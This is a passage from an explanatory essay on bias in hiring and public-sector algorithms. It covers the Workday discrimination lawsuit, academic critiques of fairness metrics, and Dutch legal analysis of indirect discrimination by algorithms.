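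Bias can also affect which job a model recommends for a candidate. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Xuechunzi Bai and colleagues (2025) adapted a psychological test of automatic associations. For example, they gave a model a list of words about careers and the home and asked it to attach either "Ben" or "Julia" to each. The score is the share of Ben's words that concern careers plus the share of Julia's words that concern the home, minus 1. If both shares are 80%, the score is 0.6, and if both are 50%, it is 0.

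They found stereotyped associations across race, gender, religion and health in eight models that had undergone alignment training. They also asked models to assign two people to different roles. GPT-4, for instance, was more likely to recommend people with African, Asian, Hispanic or Arabic names for clerical work and people with White names for supervisory positions. A paired audit cannot detect this steering if it only compares interview recommendations for the same job. But the steering may be weaker in realistic applications. When Keita and colleagues asked models to suggest ten jobs for each candidate, men's lists contained only slightly more management positions than women's.

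### The case against Workday

The main legal test of hiring software in the United States is a lawsuit against Workday, which sells personnel software. The court has not decided whether the software discriminates, and none of the audits above tested Workday's products.

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday in February 2023. In *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), Columbus' BIN 1230 reports his allegation that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's tools and that every company rejected him, in some cases within hours. The plaintiffs also allege that Workday trains its AI on data about employers' existing staff, which could reproduce past bias as Amazon's program did. Workday disputes this, saying that its tools consider only job qualifications and that its customers control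 their own hiring.

Mobley's run of rejections is weak evidence of discrimination by itself, because the chance of an offer varies with the applicant and the job. If outcomes are independent, someone with a 2% chance on each application has a 13% probability (0.98¹⁰⁰) of receiving 100 rejections in a row. The average chance appears to be higher. According to the plaintiffs, who cite a Workday witness, people submitted more than 356 million applications through the company's recruiting software in 2024 and employers made more than 27 million offers, or about one for every 13 applications. If every application had that chance, again independently, about one person in 2,600 would receive 100 rejections in a row. Showing discrimination requires comparing groups of similarly qualified applicants.

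In July 2024 the court dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but allowed disparate impact claims to proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent (Labor and Employment Law Insights). Mobley had alleged that employers delegated part of their hiring, including rejecting applicants, to the software. If he proves this, Workday could be liable even though the employers were the ones hiring.

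In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin let Mobley notify other applicants aged 40 and over that they could join the age discrimination claim. The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) describes one of Workday's tools, Candidate Skills Match. It extracts skills from a job posting and an application, compares them, and reports to the employer whether the match is "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Workday argued that it does not recommend anyone. Lin answered that software can take part in a decision without being able to reject people automatically. She found the applicants similar enough to notify because they had allegedly all faced the same system, but did not rule on whether it had treated them unfairly.

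Workday also argued that the federal age discrimination law does not protect job applicants from disparate impact. According to HR Dive, two federal appeals courts have taken that view, but neither has authority over California. In July 2026, Judge Lin refused to let Workday appeal this point before the case continued, according to Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026).

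On 22 June 2026 Lin ruled that the plaintiffs could also sue under California's employment discrimination law, even if they lived and applied for work outside California. The plaintiffs had alleged that Workday designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. Under California law, a company like Workday can be directly liable for what it does on an employer's behalf, even if the employer is not liable. State law could matter more if courts adopt the Justice Department's narrower 2026 reading of federal disparate impact law.

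The same ruling allowed the plaintiffs to pursue a claim that the software can screen out people with disabilities by using proxies such as medical leave or, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), gaps in employment. A name-based audit would not detect this either. Lin dismissed two other claims because the plaintiffs had added them without permission, not because she found them false. One concerned Asian American applicants, and the other treated Workday as an employer because it uses the tools in its own hiring.

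### Who has the evidence

The plaintiffs have had difficulty getting the data they need. Workday says publicly that it tests its products rigorously for harm to protected groups, but on 29 May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that it did not have to hand over its bias-testing data. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that attorney-client privilege covered the data because Workday's lawyers had selected it to give legal advice. Some of Workday's customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday for their applicant records, but the judge ruled that Workday did not have to produce these either, because it had no legal right to demand them from the customers.

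The ruling prevents applicants from checking Workday's reassurance against the test results, and it gives companies a reason to have lawyers run such tests. It does not imply that the tests found bias. The judge did order Workday to produce workforce reports it had prepared for the government. Workday screens its own applicants with the same tools, so these reports could show whether it knew of possible disparities.

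In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to certify a class action. Workday opposed the request on 10 November and also asked the court to break up the age discrimination group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored the overwhelming majority of these people. It adds that the plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on what caused the rejections and did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained do not include it.

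Workday also says that the plaintiffs reported the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and nearly 500 that had not. Comparing employers can help show whether the software caused rejections, but these plaintiffs joined the lawsuit because employers had rejected them. Their experiences would therefore look similar at both kinds of employer even if the software made rejection more likely. A better test would compare success rates for all older and younger applicants before and after each employer switched the feature on. The hearing on both motions is due on 9 March 2027.

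### One system, many employers

A biased recruiter affects applicants to one company, who can try elsewhere. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), the philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that an arbitrary decision by a single employer usually does not wrong the applicant. They see a moral problem when many employers use the same algorithm, or algorithms based on the same data, because a person may then lose access to a wide range of opportunities for no good reason. This can happen to someone who belongs to no protected group, such as an applicant whose résumé has an unusual layout.

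Suppose three employers each mistakenly reject 200 of the same 1,000 qualified applicants. In the first case below, their mistakes are independent. In the second, they all follow the same software. In the third, the software gives the same 200 people a low score at every employer, but recruiters make their own decisions, rejecting 70% of those 200 and 7.5% of the others.

| | Rejected by each employer | Rejected by all three |
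|---|---|---|
| Independent mistakes | 200 | 8 |
| Same software, always followed | 200 | 200 |
| Same software, recruiters decide | 200 | 69 |

An audit of any one employer would find the same error rate in every case, so the difference appears only when someone follows applicants across employers. Human review reduces the number of applicants whom every employer rejects, but in this example that number is still more than eight times what it would be if employers made mistakes independently. Recruiters may also follow recommendations more closely than the example assumes. Roy and colleagues cite an experiment in which biased recommendations from language models changed résumé reviewers' decisions.

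*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani et al., 2022) measures the effect by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the failures were independent. For the second row of the table, this is 200/8, or 25. In the paper's experiments, training separate models on the same data consistently made failures more concentrated, while starting from the same general-purpose model had less consistent effects. Applicants rejected by one employer may therefore fare little better at another that uses a different vendor, if both vendors trained their tools on similar records.

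How far this applies to Workday depends on facts the two sides dispute. The plaintiffs describe a common system that scores and sorts applicants at many employers. Workday says that two companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. If so, an applicant who scores low at one employer would not necessarily score low at the next. Comparing the same applicants' records across employers could settle the question, but each Workday customer holds its own records.

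Creel and Hellman suggest introducing some randomness so that the same people are not rejected every time. Model multiplicity makes this possible without losing accuracy, because a vendor could give each employer a different model that performs equally well. Using different models would not correct an error that they all share, such as a penalty for medical leave. It would also make discrimination harder to prove in court, since applicants could no longer point to a single system that had scored them all.

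## Ethical critiques of how the causes are described

Obermeyer's team removed most of the disparity in a hospital risk score by changing what it predicted, but this did not change the unequal spending behind the disparity. Critics of algorithmic fairness research see this as a general problem. They argue that people who call a disparity "bias" in the data or the model place its cause in the part a developer can edit, and may overlook the institution that makes the decision and the inequality that the data record.

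In *A Gray Literature Study on Fairness Requirements in AI-enabled Software Engineering*, Nguyen, Boufaied and de Souza Santos (2025) examined 65 non-academic articles, such as industry guidelines, reports and blog posts, and counted the passages that named a cause of unfairness. Their counts give some idea of how practitioners describe the causes. The table shows the five most common categories.

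| Cause named | Passages |
|---|---|
| Data | 112 |
| Model design | 48 |
| Human judgement | 28 |
| Gaps in evaluation and transparency | 8 |
| Society and its structures | 7 |

Data and model design account for 79% of these passages, and society for 3%. The search terms came from software engineering, so the review probably missed many writers who see the problem differently. The categories also overlap. Nguyen and colleagues counted arrest records that over-represent some communities as a data problem, but counted predictive policing models trained on biased historical data as a societal one. The figures therefore show how practitioners describe causes, but are weak evidence of how often each cause operates. The overlap supports the critics, since the effects of policing can be mistaken for a data problem once they are in a dataset.

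### Five abstraction traps

Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, trace the narrow view to abstraction. Computer scientists learn early to describe a program by its inputs and outputs and ignore everything around it. They argue that fairness is a property of social and legal systems, such as employment or criminal justice, so it makes no sense to call a tool fair in isolation. They name five "traps" that result from ignoring the setting. The examples below are invented.

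The framing trap is a failure to model the whole system that has to be fair. Suppose a risk tool wrongly flags 200 of 1,000 harmless defendants in each of two groups. The judge releases 100 of these people in group A but only 20 in group B. The court detains 100 harmless people from group A and 180 from group B, even though the tool's false positive rates are equal. Selbst and colleagues recommend analysing at least one social element together with the technical one, which here would mean testing the tool and the judge together.

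Programmers value reusable code, and the same method can predict loan default, reoffending or poor performance at work. The portability trap is to reuse a fairness rule in the same way. Suppose a rule requires a system to flag the 30% of each group most likely to have the predicted outcome. The outcome occurs in 40% of group A and 20% of group B, and the system ranks everyone perfectly.

| Use of the system | Group A, per 100 people | Group B, per 100 people |
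|---|---|---|
| Offering tutoring to struggling pupils | 10 need help and get none | 10 get help they do not need |
| Investigating benefit fraud | 10 commit fraud and escape | 10 face a groundless investigation |

The rule mainly harms group A in the schools and group B in the fraud office.

The formalism trap is to treat a formula as the full meaning of fairness, which also depends on procedure, context and political argument. If a firm dismisses 10 of its 200 men for theft and 10 of its 200 women for becoming pregnant, the dismissal rates are equal, but the firm has discriminated against the women. Selbst and colleagues point out that researchers have made a similar mistake with US employment law. Under an EEOC guideline, a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest rate for any group. Some researchers turned this into a definition of disparate impact, but it is only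 the first step of the legal test.

A new system can also change the behaviour and values of the people around it, and overlooking this is called the ripple effect trap. Suppose a housing office starts ranking applicants by a computed need score. Caseworkers learn which answers raise the score and coach the applicants who visit in person. Disabled applicants, who more often apply by telephone, then rank lower even though nobody has changed the model.

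Finally, the solutionism trap is to assume that the best answer involves technology. A city might build a model to predict which tenants will miss their rent and check it carefully for bias. But if most of those tenants pay late because their benefits arrive five days after the rent is due, moving the due date would help more than any prediction. Selbst and colleagues think developers are most likely to make this mistake when people still disagree about what fairness requires, or when the setting is too complex to model.

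The paper sorts mistakes into the five traps but does not measure how common they are. Avoiding the traps also has a drawback, because a system that takes account of one court's judges will be harder to use in another. There is also no obvious point where one should stop adding context. In the hospital study, a wider frame would not have helped to find the main error, because the disparity was already in the score before any doctor saw it.

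### Fair treatment under an unjust decision

A fairness measure compares how a decision affects different groups. If the decision is wrong in itself, applying it equally does not make it right. Julia Powles and Helen Nissenbaum, in *The Seductive Diversion of 'Solving' Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2018), argue that efforts to correct bias draw attention away from whether anyone should build the system at all. For example, a face recognition system that worked equally well on everyone would also be better at tracking peaceful protesters of every ethnicity.

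In *Where Fairness Fails* (2019), Anna Lauren Hoffmann similarly argues that people think about discrimination in general too narrowly, by looking for individual culprits, considering one kind of disadvantage at a time and focusing on a limited set of goods, such as jobs. A biased algorithm is easy to treat as the culprit, so replacing it may look like a full remedy, even if the institution uses the new one for the same purpose.

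In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2022), Ben Green applies this reasoning to the conflict between fairness measures that arose over COMPAS. He argues that the conflict seems inescapable largely because researchers examine one decision in isolation. Institutions can also change what follows from the decision. Suppose the false positive rates are 40% in one group and 20% in another. If a high-risk flag means 30 days in jail, harmless defendants in the two groups lose an average of 12 and 6 days. If it means a one-hour appointment with a support worker, they lose an average of 24 and 12 minutes, so the gap between the groups shrinks from 6 days to 12 minutes even though the error rates are the same.

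A bank chooses a policy for granting loans, and a legislator chooses which policies banks may adopt. Card and Smith (2020) argue in *On Consequentialism and Fairness* that research on fairness has concentrated on the bank's choice and largely ignored the wider context, including what else someone could do with the money.

Few researchers would deny that an unjust decision can satisfy a fairness measure. They disagree about whether working on such measures diverts people from larger questions, and there is little evidence that it does. The practitioner review is consistent with the claim but does not test it. Amsterdam is a counterexample, because the Participation Council had opposed Smart Check on principle for two years, but the city ended the project only after its own tests showed bias.

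### Who chooses the objective

*Disaggregated Interventions to Reduce Inequality* (2021) summarises a criticism by the economist Maximilian Kasy and the computer scientist Rediet Abebe that many fairness measures require equal treatment only for people of equal "merit", as defined by the decision-maker's objective. For a bank, merit might be the expected profit from a loan. Unequal treatment then counts as fair whenever it serves the objective, even if one applicant is less profitable than another because of past injustice.

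In an invented example, a college has one free place on a course and gives it to the applicant with the highest predicted earnings after the course.

| | Earnings with the place | Earnings without it |
|---|---|---|
| First applicant | $40,000 | $38,000 |
| Second applicant | $30,000 | $20,000 |

The college chooses the first applicant. Its predictions may be perfect, and it applies the same rule to everybody. But its choice leaves a gap of $20,000 between the two people's earnings, whereas choosing the second would leave one of $8,000.

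Kasy and Abebe propose examining how a decision affects inequality and whose welfare would have to matter most for the decision to make sense. Suppose a college uses a model to choose between two applicants for one place, and it admits the first. The place would raise the first applicant's income by $2,000 a year and the second's by $10,000. Someone who cared only about the applicants' incomes would agree with the college only if they valued a dollar for the first applicant at least five times as highly as a dollar for the second. The college might reply that its funding depends on what its graduates earn. In that case, the people who set the funding rule have more power over the outcome than the people who built the model.

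Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist, argues in *Algorithmic Injustice* (2021) that an inquiry should begin with the people a system is most likely to harm, because they notice problems that its designers overlook. Selbst and colleagues similarly observe that companies and researchers strongly influence which definition of fairness prevails, while the people subject to the technology often have little say.

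Giving affected people more power does not settle what the objective should be, because they may disagree with each other. In a neighbourhood with many burglaries and many police stops, the burglary victims and the people stopped may belong to the same poor minority, or even the same families. Card and Smith conclude that no way of valuing outcomes will be acceptable to everyone, and that promoting one as correct is "fundamentally a political act". If so, no objective is neutral, including one chosen by the people most at risk.

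### Can the effect of sex or race be isolated?

Many explanations of discrimination assume that researchers can separate the effect of someone's sex or race from the effects of everything else. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, reject this assumption. One of their examples is a study of graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, but within departments it admitted women about as often as men. Women more often applied to departments with many applicants per place. The invented figures below reproduce the overall rates with only two departments.

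| | Men who applied | Men admitted | Women who applied | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department that admits 60% | 600 | 360 | 375 | 225 |
| Department that admits 20% | 400 | 80 | 625 | 125 |
| Total | 1,000 | 440 (44%) | 1,000 | 350 (35%) |

The computer scientist Judea Pearl analyses the case with a causal diagram, in which arrows lead from each factor to the ones it influences. Sex (S) influences the choice of department (D), and both can influence admission (A):

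D = f(S) and A = g(S, D)

A researcher finds the direct effect of sex by imagining that every applicant applies to the same department and then changing only the sex on the application form. In the table, this makes no difference, so the direct effect is zero and the whole nine-percentage-point gap comes from the choice of department. Pearl treats the direct effect as the measure of intentional discrimination.

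This calculation assumes "modularity", meaning that one relationship in the diagram can change while the others stay the same. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that this assumption fails for sex because many of the things the diagram presents as effects of sex, such as which subjects people expect women to study, are part of what it means to be a woman in a particular society. Without these social features, the remaining bodily trait would, in their view, lack the social meaning that makes sex discrimination a distinctive wrong. They propose diagramming what makes up a social group, then making a moral argument about how institutions may treat that group. On this view, a direct effect of zero does not show that the university is fair. If it offers few places in the subjects that women tend to choose, a moral argument is still needed about whether that is fair to them.

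Hu and Kohler-Hausmann see the same mistake in analyses that "adjust for" characteristics correlated with race or sex. One example is the dispute over whether to adjust COMPAS scores for prior arrests, because heavier policing may be part of what it means to be Black in a particular city. They also object to most interpretations of paired-résumé audits, because these treat a change of name as a change of race alone.

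Defenders of these audits can accept much of this criticism. If an employer offers an interview for a résumé under one name but rejects the same résumé under another, the name changed the decision, whatever race consists of. The objection is more damaging to studies that claim to measure the whole effect of race by holding everything else constant. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's alternative makes it harder to reach a verdict, because people who agree on what makes up a social group can still disagree about which treatment of it is wrong.

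### Reasons to keep measuring

Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein argue in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018) that algorithms can make discrimination easier to detect. A manager who rejects an applicant may hide the reason or not know it. A model's developers have to specify its target, inputs and training data. An investigator can examine these and rerun the model with one detail changed. But this works only if the organisation keeps the material and has to disclose it. Obermeyer's team had access to this material, while the applicants suing Workday could not get its bias-testing data.

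Rejecting a flawed algorithm can also leave a worse procedure in place. *Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (Weerts, 2026), a report for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, cites an audit of DUO, the Dutch student finance agency. DUO checks whether students who receive a grant for living away from home actually do. Its staff had manually selected students with a non-European migration background for home visits six times as often as students of Dutch or European origin.

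Critics can answer that an agency has options besides its present staff and a new algorithm. It could choose people at random, which gives everyone the same chance of being investigated, but more investigations would then find nothing. If 5% of recipients break the rules, 1,000 random checks will find about 50 of them and trouble about 950 people who have done nothing wrong. Some of the data professionals Weerts interviewed found random checks hard to justify within their organisations because inspectors felt the checks wasted their time.

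The critics also need measurements to make their case. Without figures for each group, nobody could have shown that the hospital score underestimated Black patients' illness. Collecting those figures is difficult in Europe, where data protection law forbids organisations to process information on ethnic origin or sexual orientation unless an exception applies. Weerts describes a partial solution, a tool from the Dutch government's economic research bureau that lets an agency have its algorithm tested through a third party without seeing the sensitive data.

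In *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020), Sina Fazelpour and Zachary Lipton argue that much of the research measures how far the present world departs from an imagined, perfectly fair one, and aims to reduce the difference. This can mislead because it ignores how the difference arose and who has a duty to address it. Suppose an employer interviews 30% of applicants from one group and 20% from another. The distance from the ideal is ten percentage points whatever the cause, but the employer's responsibility depends on the cause. If the cause is prejudice in its own past ratings, it should correct them. If the cause is that the city's schools taught the second group badly, the employer may have a duty to offer training, but the city bears more of the responsibility.

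Their argument also applies to critics of algorithms. An imagined institution without prejudice is a poor standard for deciding whether to replace a biased official with a less biased program. It is more useful to compare the available options, including those that require changes outside the software.

### Fairness measures and the legal test

The legal test for indirect discrimination compares outcomes between groups, as fairness measures do, but Dutch and EU law allow a difference that has an objective justification. Weerts concluded that fairness measures can contribute to the test but cannot replace it. People must first decide which outcome counts as a disadvantage, which characteristics to check, whom to compare and how large a difference requires action.

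These decisions affect which statistics are useful. An investigation is a disadvantage even if it leads to no penalty, and a higher average risk score can count as unequal treatment even if nobody crosses the threshold. Calibration and the AUC describe the quality of a score more than what happens to a person, so Weerts considers them less useful for the legal test than selection rates or error rates. Calibration, which Northpointe relied on to defend COMPAS, would therefore not be enough to answer such a complaint. No fixed number separates lawful from unlawful differences, and the American 80% guideline does not apply in the Netherlands.

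In one of Weerts's examples, a recruitment tool selects 60% of men and 33% of women. The gap narrows when the employer compares people with similar work experience.

| | Men selected | Women selected |
|---|---|---|
| Little experience | 40% | 30% |
| Much experience | 80% | 80% |

Experience explains most of the difference, but these figures cannot establish whether the job requires experience. The employer may have a justification if it does, but otherwise the preference for experience may itself be indirect discrimination.

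An organisation can justify a disparity only if it has a legitimate aim and pursues it in a suitable, necessary and proportionate way. Its approach may not count as necessary if there is a fairer alternative, even one that costs marginally more or works slightly less well, so it cannot reject a fairer model merely because that model is a little less accurate. Weerts also thinks it is difficult, perhaps impossible, to justify a disparity produced by a complex model, because nobody can explain why the part of the model that causes it is relevant and indispensable.

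A court weighing proportionality can consider what would happen without the algorithm, so the argument that the alternatives are worse has a place in the law, but a limited one. The institute's summary, *Onderzoek kwantitatieve methoden om algoritmische discriminatie te meten en te voorkomen* (College voor de Rechten van de Mens, 2026), states that if an algorithm selects protected groups too often without justification and the organisation can find no remedy, it may not use the algorithm. Returning to human selection would not exempt the organisation, since the same prohibition applies to its staff.

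Weerts is sceptical of "debiasing", the technical methods that train a model to be as accurate as possible while keeping a fairness measure within a set limit. Error rates can differ because the model predicts poorly for one group, because the groups really differ, or because past assessors were prejudiced. A method that only equalises error rates treats these cases alike. If the labels are prejudiced, such a method may select more people from the disadvantaged group without finding those whom prejudice had excluded. As Weerts told Cursor, there are "a billion ways" to select equal numbers of men and women, and many of them may not achieve what equality was meant to achieve.

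Weerts interviewed 14 data professionals from the Dutch public and semi-public sector. None of them used debiasing methods, and several were reluctant to. They also hardly used measures based on causal counterfactuals, so Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection to those measures matters more for research than for these organisations. Fourteen interviews are too few to establish what is typical, even in the Netherlands, but they suggest that some practitioners already agree with the critics that they should find the cause of a disparity before they try to correct it.

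### Moral choices inside a metric

A metric may conceal a choice even when everyone can inspect it. Datta, Nissani and colleagues (2022) argue in *Tensions Between the Proxies of Human Values in AI* that measurable stand-ins for fairness, privacy and transparency give the impression that a system already respects those values. They count more than 21 formal definitions of fairness. Suppose a city council asks for a "fair" fraud detection system and the developers equalise the false discovery rate across groups. They have prioritised making flags equally reliable over giving innocent residents in each group the same chance of avoiding an investigation, and the council may never learn that they made this choice.

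Other values can change in the same way. Selbst and colleagues note that the law recognises at least seven purposes of punishment, including rehabilitation, deterrence and retribution. A risk score used in sentencing measures only how dangerous someone is likely to be. Judges who see the score in every case may come to give public protection more weight than the other purposes, even though no legislature has decided that they should.

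Privacy also has a formal stand-in, differential privacy, but it does not address whether an organisation should have collected someone's data. It can harm small groups even when nobody is training a model. Datta and colleagues cite a finding that its use in the US census reduced the reported population of Native American reservations with fewer than 5,000 people by an average of 34%. Census figures help determine where federal money goes, so a small community could lose funding for a road or a school.

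Developers who choose a metric may not realise they are making a trade-off, whereas the British police chiefs who lowered their face search threshold knew what it would do. This difference affects both blame and the remedy. Publishing the test results would have exposed the police decision. To expose a choice that nobody noticed, developers need to record which other metrics were available and who would have gained or lost under each.

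Disclosure has further weaknesses. Datta and colleagues report that developers can train a discriminatory model so that two popular explanation tools, LIME and SHAP, fail to reveal what it is doing. Accurate figures can also mislead. One of Weerts's interviewees pointed out that the difference between selection rates of 25% and 30% can be presented as 5 percentage points or as 20%. Some interviewees also said that organisations worried about their reputation had decided not to check for discrimination. A duty to publish test results would give such organisations another reason to avoid tests, unless the law also required testing.

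People may also understand a trade-off and reject it. Datta and colleagues cite a study in which people who better understood demographic parity (equal selection rates) liked it less. This is a reason to explain such choices early, while people can still change them. But a benefit claimant who learns of a trade-off usually has no other welfare office to go to, so being told about it does not mean they consented. Those who made the choice still have to justify it to the people it disadvantages.

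Several of Weerts's interviewees said that developers should not have to make these choices, and felt that organisations left developers too much of the responsibility. In 2026 the Staatscommissie, a Dutch state commission on discrimination and racism, similarly found that the government often used data-driven profiling without an explicit democratic decision about whether it was desirable, and that officials often presented it as a technical choice. On 8 May the commission urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling, according to NL Times' *State Commission against Discrimination and Racism*. Its chair, Joyce Sylvester, said the government must be open about its choices and show that profiling works and does no harm (NL Times).

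Elected representatives have a better claim than developers to decide what a public system is for and how much a wrongful investigation matters compared with a missed fraud, because they answer to voters. But a majority may accept harms that fall mainly on a minority, so courts need the power to overrule representatives. Representatives also cannot debate every threshold, so they would have to set limits and leave the details to officials. To set those limits, they need developers to explain how each option would affect people. Some of the organisations in Weerts's study already define the disadvantage in plain language before they choose a metric, and several discuss such choices in multidisciplinary teams. The interviewees wanted to learn from other organisations' decisions, but most of those discussions are private.
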